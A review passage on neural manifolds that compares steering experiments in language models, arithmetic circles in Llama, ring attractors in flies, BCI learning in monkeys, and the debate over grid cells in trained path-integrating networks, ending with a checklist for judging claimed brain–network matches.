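The steering experiment compares two routes between the same pair of averages, $h_0$ and $h_1$:

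$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t)=(1-t)h_0+th_1,\qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t)=s\bigl((1-t)u_0+tu_1\bigr)$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $s$ is the spline, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two averages along it. The researchers replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a route and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. On an evenly spaced circle of weekdays, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes the centre at a distance of 22% of the radius, far from any natural activation.

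Along the curve, probability moved steadily from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

To measure how unnatural an output $p$ is, Wurgaft and colleagues used its Bhattacharyya distance to the nearest distribution $q$ on the output curve:

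$$d(p,q)=-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the natural output for Monday gives Monday a probability of 0.9 and each neighbouring day 0.05. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is $-\ln\sqrt{0.45}=0.40$ away from it. The table gives the average distance along each route. Its last two columns are for a reverse test, explained below.

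| Task | Unnaturalness, curve | Unnaturalness, line | Reverse test $R^2$ | Line $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Outputs along the straight line were on average 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as those along the spline. This difference is large and consistent, but part of it was predictable. The spline passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday on its way to Thursday, and steering at those points is the same as substitution, so only the stretches between averages test the curve. Comparing the spline with straight segments joining the same averages would show how much the smooth bending adds. Both routes end at the same point, so the curve offers no advantage to someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday.

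In the reverse test, which starts from the outputs, Wurgaft and colleagues took a path along the output curve and used an optimisation algorithm to search 32 dimensions of activation space for activations that would produce each distribution on that path. They then measured how closely the resulting activation path followed the spline through the natural activations. It followed the spline considerably more closely than a straight line did for every task, although the match for ages was only moderate.

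This is useful evidence because the search was optimized only to reproduce the outputs. But the weekday distributions have only seven free values, so many points in 32 dimensions should produce nearly the same output, and which one the search finds may depend on where it starts. The $R^2$ also measures fit only in the directions the spline path spans, so it misses departures in any other direction.

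Two further experiments went beyond single curves. In one, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the nodes of a 5×5 grid and showed Llama a random walk between neighbouring nodes. This arrangement doesn't exist in the training text, so Llama had to learn it from the prompt. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted row but barely changed the column, and steering along the other did the reverse.

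The other experiment used a small recurrent network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering the network's activations along the curve moved the pictured car smoothly uphill, while steering along the straight line gave blurred or ambiguous pictures. Distances along the activation and output curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The pictures are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation, which means little because the researchers computed the "output" distribution from the distances between an activation and the average activations.

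The researchers knew the structure of all these tasks beforehand. They knew the order of the weekdays before they drew the spline, and the model's answers were themselves weekdays, so the same order was visible in the outputs. Researchers don't know the structure of a concept such as flattery or refusal in advance, and the concept would show up across a whole reply instead of in one token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they steered the final answer and not an intermediate step in a calculation. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, so the results show that the last few layers respond to position on the ring, but not that the model uses the ring to work out the answer.

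### Adding on circles

A ring is a natural shape for calculating with weekdays or months, and small networks do calculate this way. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer trained on modular addition. As *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the finding, the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so sums wrap around automatically. It does this on several circles that turn at different speeds. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a candidate answer $c$ gets a score of the form

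$$\sum_k\cos\bigl(\omega_k(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

As with Haiku's boundary heads, using several circles makes the peak sharper. For sums modulo 12, if the only circle turns once every 12 numbers, the answers on either side of the correct one get 87% of its score. Adding a circle that turns five times over the same 12 numbers lowers their total score to zero, and the best wrong answer then gets half the correct answer's score.

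Such circles depend on training. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to read the last digit of a number from its angle on a circle in the token embeddings. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Their accuracy was 84% in a transformer trained on nine-digit addition, but 11% in one trained on three-digit addition.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B adds months on its circle of months. They asked it questions like "What month is six months after August?", as well as similar questions about weekdays and hours. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

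They first used distributed alignment search to find where the addition happens. At the last token, just before the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 18, swapping the subspace that encodes the month or the offset changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the month had dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the subspace that encodes the answer now worked almost every time. The MLP therefore appears to combine the month and the offset.

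Circular probes found the circle of months at the month's own token in every layer tested. At the last token, where the addition happens, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The circle can therefore be decoded at the month's token even though the model does the addition at another token without one. The probes searched only the top five principal components, so their failure to find a circle at layer 18 is weak evidence on its own.

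A transfer between tasks gives much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from month questions into ordinary sums such as "a+b=". For six months after August, the model answered 14, because August is month 8 and 8 + 6 = 14. If it had added on a circle of twelve months, it would have answered 2, for February. Intermediate sums of 9 and 21 also gave different numbers, although both correspond to September and would share a point on that circle.

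The transfer worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. It never made the model output a month. The transfer also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. When the model answered a month question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the transferred activity still gave the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. Copying activity in the opposite direction, from sums to the other three tasks, gave the expected weekday, month or hour at least 40% of the time.

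These results also show a limit of substitution. Engels and colleagues had changed a model's answers by moving the weekday to another point on its circle in early layers. This showed that the model takes the day from the circle, but left open whether the model then adds by rotating around the circle. If the models in that study work like Llama 3.1 8B, they turn the day into a number before adding.

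At layer 18, linear probes could read the sum's position on its own set of circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal arithmetic. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which lies at 0° on the circle of period 2, 144° on period 5, 72° on period 10 and 36° on period 20. Short periods separate neighbouring sums well, and long ones separate sums that are far apart.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on ordinary sums and could use them to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. Testing on new tasks in this way guards against the illusion described above. But they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, and Modell's steering of dates used a factor of 100. Activations that large don't occur naturally, and other parts of the model may carry some of the same information.

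The last step was to find the weights. Each neuron in this MLP adds the vector

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top h)\,(u^\top h)\,d$$

to the residual stream, where $h$ is the input, $g$, $u$ and $d$ are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The product lets one neuron combine two inputs. In one neuron with a period of 5, the $g$ part is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the $u$ part when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. If both are active, the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

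Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 neurons whose output vectors lay most strongly in the subspace for sums. These neurons make up about 0.2% of the layer and form separate groups, one for each period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the correct angle on that group's circle.

Silencing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Silencing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP lowered it only to 86%. That smaller drop occurred mostly when both numbers were large, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods. Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2 and distinguish odd sums from even ones. Silencing only these two shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, a specific error that general damage would be unlikely to cause.

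Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. They studied only forward addition in one model, and the model might use a different mechanism to answer a question such as "what month is four months before July?" Their study and the steering study are both part of Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) and share several authors, so neither is an independent check on the other.

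### Moving the heading bump in a fly

Biologists have carried out something close to substitution in the fruit fly. Its heading neurons, called E-PG neurons, are physically arranged in a ring in a brain region called the ellipsoid body. A single bump of activity, about 90° wide, marks the fly's heading, so researchers can see the position on the manifold directly through a microscope.

In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tethered flies and had them fly in a virtual arena. The flies' E-PG neurons carried one protein that glows when the neurons are active and another that lets light excite them. The researchers used a laser to excite neurons at a chosen place on the ring while recording the whole population.

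A new bump formed there and the original faded. When the laser stopped, the new bump settled at a natural strength, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly around the ring. If the neurons had only copied activity from another circuit, the original bump should have returned.

The drift also helped to distinguish between two kinds of circuit. In a winner-take-all network, where the most active group suppresses all the others, bumps should sometimes vanish and reappear at distant places. In a continuous attractor network, a bump can slide to neighbouring positions, which is what the researchers observed. When they excited two places at once, strong enough excitation at one always suppressed the bump at the other, which is evidence of inhibition across the ring.

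They then made the bump jump by 90° or by 180°. The laser power required didn't differ significantly, which fits a model with excitation between near neighbours and equal inhibition at all longer distances. A model with broad, cosine-shaped connections would require more power for the longer jump. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024), the fly circuit has both the connections and the activity of a ring attractor, but nobody has been able to measure the corresponding connections between head direction cells in mammals.

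The experiment shows that the circuit itself maintains the position of the bump, but not that the fly steers by it. Creating a new bump didn't significantly disturb the flies' behaviour overall, but this isn't strong evidence against a role in steering, because in darkness the bump of a tethered flying fly seldom follows its turns. In 2019, Jonathan Green and colleagues tested whether flies steer by the bump, using walking flies that were holding a straight course. When the researchers rotated the heading signal, the flies slowed and turned in the direction that would bring the signal back to its earlier angle.

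### What monkeys can learn to produce

A brain-computer interface allows a different kind of experiment, in which the researcher changes what the activity does and leaves the animal to produce it. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, had two monkeys move a cursor with the activity of 85 to 91 units in primary motor cortex. Leaving out a smoothing step, the cursor's velocity was

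$$v=BAy,$$

where $y$ lists the units' activity, $A$ reduces it to ten shared patterns of activity, and $B$ turns those patterns into horizontal and vertical velocity. The ten patterns span what the researchers call the intrinsic manifold. They estimated it again every day, while the monkey used an easy mapping or, on some days, watched the cursor move by itself.

They then changed the mapping without warning. A change to $B$ kept the mapping within the manifold, so the monkey had to use familiar activity patterns for new movements. A change to $A$ moved it outside the manifold, so the monkey had to produce new combinations of activity.

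For example, suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate, and the cursor's speed to the right depends on the sum of their rates. If the researcher reverses the direction, the monkey can compensate by lowering both rates where it used to raise them. If the speed depends instead on the difference between the two rates, the cursor won't move until the monkey makes the neurons fire at different rates.

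The monkeys largely regained control of the cursor within a few hundred trials in 42 sessions with mappings inside the manifold, but their performance stayed poor in 54 sessions with mappings outside it. When the original mapping returned, they were briefly clumsy after an inside mapping but not after an outside one, which is further evidence that they had adapted only to the inside mappings.

Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of mapping for how much they impaired performance at first, how far they lay from the original mapping and how much single neurons' tuning would have to change. These controls make it hard to attribute the result to differences in those factors. But each session lasted only hours, and Sadtler and colleagues suggest that practice over several days might expand or reorient the manifold. In 2019, Emily Oby and colleagues reported that new activity patterns emerge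 with long-term learning.

The order of the activity is also hard to change. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, Oby, Degenhart and colleagues (2025) challenged monkeys to reverse natural sequences of motor cortex activity, and the monkeys could not. They failed even with visual feedback and a reward for succeeding, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work. In the commentary *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) writes that these sequences cannot change rapidly, so they might still change through slower learning.

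### Forcing a state and learning to reach it

Steering a language model forces its activity into a chosen state to test how that state affects later layers, whereas the interface experiments retrain monkeys to test which states a circuit can produce. A dimension could strongly influence behaviour even though the animal can't control it at will, and an animal could control a dimension that has little effect on its normal movements.

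The researchers built the interface's rule for turning activity into cursor movement, so they know exactly which activity moves the cursor. This is little evidence about how motor cortex moves an arm. A language model's readout, however, is part of the trained network, so successful steering is evidence about how the model itself works.

The interface does avoid the main weakness of steering. The monkey's brain generates every pattern itself, so experimenters can't create an impossible state and mistake its disruptive effects for meaningful ones. The fly experiment has elements of both methods. The laser imposes an artificial state, but the circuit then has time to respond, and the bump's persistence shows that the circuit can maintain the new state. A transformer's activation at one layer and token can't settle in this way, because the later layers process whatever the experimenter inserts.

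The monkey experiments concern a flat ten-dimensional subspace, so they don't test whether activity has to follow a curve within it. A mapping that rewarded activity inside a ring, but not on it, would test this. A similar experiment on a network would attach a new, fixed readout to one layer, aligned with the manifold in some runs and not in others. It would then measure how quickly training adapts the layers before the readout. Both kinds of readout would need to start with equally poor performance, as they did for the monkeys.

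## Judging a claimed match between a brain and a network

A network can depend on a manifold without resembling a brain in any other respect. Claims of resemblance usually rest on the tuning curves of single units, the arrangement of the population vectors or, less often, the mechanism that produces these patterns. A match at one level doesn't imply a match at the others. Grid cells are the best-studied case, because researchers have argued for years about what it means when a trained network develops them.

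### Grid-like units in networks that track position

Animals can track their location by adding up their own movements, an ability called path integration. Grid cells seem to support it. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, a genetic change in mice disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration.

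In 2018, two groups trained artificial networks on versions of this task. The standard choice is a recurrent network, which computes its activity $g$ at each moment from its previous activity and the current velocity $v$:

$$g_{t+1}=\sigma(Wg_t+Bv_t+b)$$

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to report an animal's $x$ and $y$ coordinates. Some units developed grid-like maps, although the grids were often square. Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger system to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells with Gaussian fields, and also reported grid-like units. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argued that hexagonal grids require units whose activity can't be negative. They also gave the simulated place cells an inhibitory surround, so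 that each target unit's activity dipped below its baseline in a ring around its field. The three studies could be taken to show that path integration by itself leads to grid cells, which would explain why brains have them.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 m square, varying the architecture, the nonlinear function, the training algorithm and the target. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit with a grid score above 0.8. The grid score is high when a unit's pattern matches itself after a rotation of 60° but not of 30°. Grids never appeared when the target was a pair of coordinates or a set of plain Gaussian fields.

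The Fourier transform shows why the surround matters. At distance $r$ from its centre, a target unit with a surround has the activity

$$P(r)=\alpha_E e^{-r^2/2\sigma_E^2}-\alpha_I e^{-r^2/2\sigma_I^2}.$$

According to Sorscher and colleagues' theory, training favours the spatial waves that carry the most power in the targets. For plain Gaussian fields these are the longest waves, which don't form a lattice. Adding a surround twice as wide as the centre can change this, depending on how the two Gaussians are scaled. If they have equal volume, they cancel for the longest waves, and power peaks at a wavelength of about $6.5\sigma_E$, or 78 cm for $\sigma_E=12$ cm. Three such waves 60° apart add up to a hexagonal grid. If the two Gaussians have equal height instead, the longest waves carry about 100 times as much power as the strongest intermediate wave, and no lattice should form.

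Schaeffer and colleagues found that the papers from Sorscher's group described Gaussians of equal height, but the code used a function that roughly equalises their volumes. Networks trained on the equal-height version had no grids. Even within the range of heights that the theory allows, only one of 1,086 networks matched the grid scores from the original code, and two others that differed from that network only in their random seed did not. The grids also disappeared when the targets had fields of varied sizes and several fields per cell, as real place cells do, although the networks still tracked position well.

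The share of 11,000 networks that develop grids depends on which settings the researchers try, so it is not the probability that path integration produces grids. The brain could also use one of the rare settings that work. The shape of the target controls whether grids develop, which is more damaging because plain Gaussians fit real place cells better than Gaussians with a surround do.

Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, which assesses the claim of fragility in the context of their earlier theory. According to that theory, developed most fully in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), hexagonal grids require non-negative firing. A network that has no grids is therefore not evidence against the theory if it fails to meet the theory's conditions. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues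 responded in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), where they maintain that networks trained to path integrate almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it by other means. The two sides agree more about when grids appear than about whether path integration explains them.

### What newer models add

Later work has shown that grids and path integration can each occur without the other. In *Learning grid cells by predictive coding*, Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024) found that their model could still path integrate with plain Gaussian targets but lost its hexagonal grids. When they removed the velocity input instead, the model could no longer path integrate, but grids still emerged.

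Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025) trained a network that path integrates without any grid-like units, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*. They used no simulated place cells as targets. A fixed formula reads the position from the output units' activities $p_i$:

$$\hat x=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\mu_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average location at which unit $i$ is active. The output units developed single, roughly Gaussian fields, and many recurrent units fired along the walls. The formula helps explain the place-like fields, because a unit with two distant fields would have its $\mu_i$ between them, where it is inactive, and would pull the estimate towards the wrong place. The wall-tuned units are more informative, because nothing in the formula directly requires them.

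In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) removed position from the training goal. Their network of 2,048 units predicts its next sensory observation from its own movement and a partly masked current observation. Each unit is either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, as neurons are usually assumed to be. After training, 307 units counted as place-like and 58 as grid-like.

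These counts depend on how the researchers define and train the units. Across ten random seeds, the model averaged 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19), while the number of place-like units hardly varied. Lowering the required grid score from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the grid-like count from 58 to 542. Allowing units to mix excitation and inhibition lowered the grid-like count to 3. The objection about hand-made targets doesn't apply to this model, but its grids still depend on particular design choices. Both kinds of unit also appeared without movement input, probably because successive observations reveal how the animal moved.

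Dorrell and Whittington argue that a theory of grid cells should explain three properties besides the hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same module have shifted copies of the same map. There are several modules, with different spacings. Some cells, called conjunctive cells, fire at grid locations only when the animal faces a particular direction.

| Kind of model | Hexagonal maps | Shifted copies | Several modules | Conjunctive cells |
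|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient code for position, no path integration | Some versions | No | Not reliably | No |
| Standard recurrent network trained to path integrate | With suitable targets or constraints | Yes | No | No |
| Network with a separate weight matrix for each movement | Yes | Yes | With a suitable training goal | No |
| Hand-designed continuous attractor network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

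The second property gives path integration a role that the hexagonal pattern alone does not. When all the cells in a module share one map, the active cell and the animal's step together determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. A code that doesn't have to support path integration distinguishes locations better if its maps differ in orientation, because shifted copies of one map all confuse the same pairs of locations. Models optimized only for accurate coding produce grids in two orientations 30° apart, which researchers don't find in rats. Adding path integration to these models aligns the grids.

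Several grid-cell modules appear only when the training goal stops rewarding the network for separating locations that are already easy to tell apart. Both models known to produce them use a goal that Dorrell, Whittington and their colleagues proposed, so this part of the review partly assesses its authors' own work. Overall, they conclude that grid cells are an efficient code for position under biological limits, and that this code also allows path integration. This conclusion is more cautious than the original claim and is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that path integration alone isn't enough to produce grid cells.

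### Tuned units without training

Spatial tuning can arise without a spatial task or any training. Xiaoliang Luo, Robert Mok and Bradley Love moved a simulated animal through a virtual room and analysed how vision networks designed to recognise objects responded. They found place-like, border-like and direction-like units, even in networks with random weights. They could also decode location from the units that didn't meet the criteria for any of these types.

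A short calculation shows why this should be expected. The view changes smoothly as an animal moves, so a unit that adds up the view with random weights has a smooth random response across the floor, like a landscape of hills and valleys. Suppose the similarity of its responses at two places falls with distance as a Gaussian whose width is a quarter of the room's side. If the unit is active only where its response is at least $u$ standard deviations above average, the expected number of separate firing fields is approximately

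$$\bar n=\left(\frac{uT^2}{(2\pi)^{3/2}}+\frac{T}{\pi}\right)e^{-u^2/2}+q,$$

where $T=4$ is the room's side divided by the Gaussian's width and $q$ is the share of the floor above the threshold. For $u=1.5$, $q$ is 7% and $\bar n$ is about 1.0. If the fields are scattered independently, more than a third of these random units have exactly one.

The obvious control is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If 37% of untrained units and 40% of trained ones qualify as place cells, training has contributed very little to the match. Smooth noise is another useful baseline. In the grid cell dispute, Sorscher and colleagues showed that the hexagonal patterns Banino's group had reported were no stronger than those in filtered noise.

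Researchers should also apply the criteria to the raw images. They should test whether a unit responds to the simulated animal's location or to its view, by turning the animal on the spot or changing the pictures on the walls while it stays in place. Silencing the selected units should hurt performance more than silencing equally active units that failed the criteria.

### Comparing geometry

Methods that compare whole populations don't require pairing individual units, but each ignores different properties of the responses. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the analyst presents the same $n$ inputs to both systems and, within each system, computes the distance between the population vectors for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances. Rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging either system's set of vectors doesn't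 affect the score. If the analyst correlates ranks, any distortion that preserves the order of the distances also leaves the score unchanged.

Procrustes distance is stricter. It rotates one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of population vectors, one row per input, each centred and scaled to a total squared length of 1, then

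$$d^2=\min_Q\|X-YQ\|^2=2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*.$$

The matrix $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. This sum can be used as a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match. If one system has fewer units, the analyst adds columns of zeros to its data.

Linear regression is the most common method for comparing language models with brains, and the most lenient. It predicts one system's activity from a weighted sum of the other's, so it can stretch some directions, shrink others and discard the rest.

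The four scores below compare a flat circle with the ring of Gaussian tuning curves at $\sigma=0.075$, without noise and with the mean subtracted.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| RSA with ranks | 1.00 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.76 |
| Regression, circle predicted from ring ($R^2$) | 1.00 |
| Regression, ring predicted from circle ($R^2$) | 0.58 |

RSA gives a perfect score because distance increases with angular separation on both shapes. But the ring also has waves with two or more cycles per turn, which account for 42% of its variance and are absent from the circle. Without them, no linear readout can separate north and south from east and west. None of these measures detects differences in tuning either, since populations with different tuning can share a geometry.

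Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary can separate two groups of points. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) applied it to language models in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Label each activation $x_i$ with $y_i=+1$ or $-1$, and let $\mathcal V$ be the cone formed by all non-negative combinations of the vectors $y_ix_i$. The capacity for two groups is

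$$\alpha=\frac{2}{N^*},\qquad N^*=\left\langle\|\Pi_{\mathcal V}(t)\|^2\right\rangle_t,$$

where $t$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, $\Pi_{\mathcal V}$ projects it onto the cone, and the brackets denote an average over $t$. Roughly, $N^*$ is the number of random dimensions needed to keep the groups separable.

A linear probe would fit the labels perfectly in each of these two extreme cases, but their capacities differ greatly. If every activation in one group equals $v$ and every activation in the other equals $-v$, the cone is a single ray, $N^*$ is ½ and the capacity is 4. If 256 activations are all perpendicular to one another, $N^*$ is 128 and the capacity is 0.016.

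Chun and colleagues found a similar divergence in the language model Ministral 3 8B Reasoning when they asked it to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions step by step. The capacity for each intermediate answer rose just before the model wrote it, fell soon after, and rose again, less strongly, when a later step needed the answer. Probe accuracy stayed high long after the first rise.

Capacity can't be used to tell whether two systems arrange a variable in the same order. Shuffling the weekdays around a ring doesn't change the capacity averaged over all ways of splitting them into two groups, but it sharply lowers the RSA score. A brain and a network could therefore have equal capacity for weekdays even if only one of them has a ring in calendar order.

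### Dimension and the prediction of brain activity

A regression score can be high because a model resembles the brain or because it gives the regression a rich set of patterns to combine. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested the second possibility to explain a puzzling result. An earlier study had reported that networks trained to path integrate predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, but Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in networks of this kind. They retrained the same architectures and found that those with higher participation ratios also had higher published scores. They describe this as preliminary evidence.

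Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) examined the same question for language in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from three people who each heard about 20 hours of stories, and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. For each layer of six language models, they measured how well the activations predicted the brain responses and estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension on 10,000 unrelated snippets of text.

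Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for electrode recordings. A layer's ability to predict the next word was a weaker indicator of how well it predicted brain activity. The best layers for predicting brain activity were 40% to 70% of the way through the model. In three speech models, the correlation with intrinsic dimension was only 0.40 for fMRI and 0.29 for electrode recordings.

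Cheng and colleagues conclude that models resemble the brain because both build up abstract meaning, and that intrinsic dimension marks where in a model this happens. Layers with higher intrinsic dimension tend to predict brain responses better, but this correlation alone is weak support. Both quantities peak in the middle layers, and anything else that peaks there would correlate with them too. Neighbouring layers are also similar, so they are not independent data points. They also trained models to predict brain responses, and this raised the models' intrinsic dimension. That is a stronger test, but it doesn't show that raising the dimension by other means would improve prediction.

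In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) looked for the directions within a layer that predict brain responses. They first fitted an ordinary regression, with weights $W$, from activations $X$ to brain responses. They then found the $k$ strongest patterns $V_k$ in the predicted responses $XW$, kept only the activation directions $WV_k$ that produce those patterns, and refitted the regression.

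In three datasets, 1% to 3% of a model's dimensions predicted brain activity as well as all of them did. For Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is about 40 to 120 directions. Principal component analysis usually needed hundreds, so the directions that predict the brain are not the ones with the most variance. Directions found in one group of participants also worked for a person outside the group, and partly worked in other datasets.

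The small number of predictive directions may reflect the recordings more than the models. If a dataset contains only 20 response patterns above the noise, a regression can't benefit from more than 20 directions, however alike the two systems are. Paris and Finn's models also included a GPT-2 with random weights, so a compact predictive subspace isn't a sign that a model has learned language.

Their result is consistent with Cheng and colleagues', because a layer with many features gives the regression more possible predictors, even if the fit uses only a few directions. But neither study shows that a model and a brain share a manifold for any particular variable, because the regression can discard most of the model's geometry.

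A model can even fit recorded neurons well while working quite differently inside. In *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) examined a network that other researchers had trained to predict the responses of neurons in mouse visual cortex. They showed it moving gratings, dots and lines, and compared its internal activity with recordings from the mouse retina and primary visual cortex. They plotted how the population's activity changed over time, and made maps in which each point was a neuron and neurons with similar responses lay close together.

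The early layers contained a large group of units that responded strongly to everything, unlike anything in the retina. Bertram and colleagues traced this group to the edges of the image, where the network pads its input, and it disappeared when they sampled only units from the centre. In the recurrent part, activity for different stimuli was more tangled than in the mouse. Near the output, units formed separate clusters, and units within a cluster responded almost identically, whereas real cells of one type vary more. The final predictions still resembled real neurons because the network combined many of these specialised responses. Since the network was trained to produce a good fit at the output, that fit is weak evidence about the earlier stages.

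### Attractors and feedforward rings

A continuous attractor network generates its manifold through its own connections. In a simple version, the firing rates $r$ follow

$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt}=-r+g(Wr+\text{input}),$$

and the weights $W$ let a bump of activity sustain itself at any position. Burak and Fiete (2009) showed in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* that such a network can produce regular triangular grids from velocity and heading alone. In these models, conjunctive cells receive input from grid cells and send their output to grid cells whose maps are shifted in the direction of movement, which pushes the bump along. Dorrell and Whittington cite estimates of connections in real animals, based on spike timing, that match this shifted pattern.

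Trained recurrent networks with the standard velocity input seem to work differently. Two studies from the same research group in Oslo, including *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration in virtual agents* (2023), found that cells with striped maps do the path integration and that the network can do it without its grid cells. A later analysis found that the striped cells form ring attractors, each tracking movement along one direction, and that the grid cells are built from them. These networks can therefore match the brain's hexagonal tuning and aligned grids without matching its mechanism.

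A feedforward network can produce a ring without an attractor. In the early layers of the mouse vision model, activity traced loops in response to moving gratings. Bertram and colleagues attribute the loops to convolutional layers, which preserve the repetition in a grating's motion. The loops come from the stimulus, and those layers have no mechanism that would keep the activity on a loop.

The two explanations predict different responses to disturbance. In an attractor, activity pushed off the ring returns to it, but activity pushed along the ring stays at its new position. Noise along the ring therefore accumulates, and the typical error grows with the square root of time. If the bump typically drifts by 5° in one second without input, it should drift by about 10° in four seconds and 30° in 36. In a feedforward pass, removing the input sends the activity to a single default point, and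 errors don't build up from one input to the next. The grid cell torus persists in sleep, as expected of an attractor.

Other differences between brains and transformers also lead to testable predictions.

| Property | Brain | Transformer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Circuits feed back on themselves continuously | Each layer runs once per token; earlier tokens remain available to attention | Position persists without input in an attractor; a transformer has to recompute it or look it up |
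| Noise | Responses to the same input vary | The same input gives essentially the same activation | Brains need well-separated, redundant codes; a transformer can use a manifold with very little variance |
| Non-negative activity | Firing rates can't fall below zero | Residual stream coordinates can be negative | Localised tuning is likelier in neurons and ReLU units than along residual stream axes |
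| Normalisation | Overall activity can change, as in slow-wave sleep | Most models rescale the vector before each layer reads it | Enlarging the whole vector barely changes a transformer layer's output, so angles matter more than lengths |
| Superposition | Some circuits are largely dedicated to one variable | Many concepts share the same dimensions | Ringing and interference from unrelated content should be stronger in the transformer |

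The table describes tendencies. Its last row is the least certain, because many brain areas also mix variables. Recurrent artificial networks share the first property with brains, so they are a better place to look for attractors than transformers are.

### Checking a claim about "place cells"

A reader who comes across a claim that a network has place cells can check it with these questions:

1. How many units did the researchers test, how many qualified, and how does the number change with the threshold and the random seed?
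2. How many units qualify in an untrained copy of the network, in smooth noise and in the raw input?
3. Did the training target contain localised fields, or did the readout reward them?
4. Do the fields reappear in data that the researchers didn't use to select the units?
5. Does a unit keep firing at the same place when the view changes, or does it respond to the view?
6. Do the units share properties of real place cells that played no part in their selection, such as changing their fields in a new room or clustering around rewards?
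7. If the claim rests on a similarity score, what does that measure ignore, and how well does one animal's brain match another's by the same measure?
8. Does silencing these units impair navigation more than silencing equally active units without place-like tuning?
9. If the claim includes an attractor, does the activity stay on the manifold without input and return to it after a push?
10. Did the model predict anything about real place cells that researchers confirmed only afterwards?
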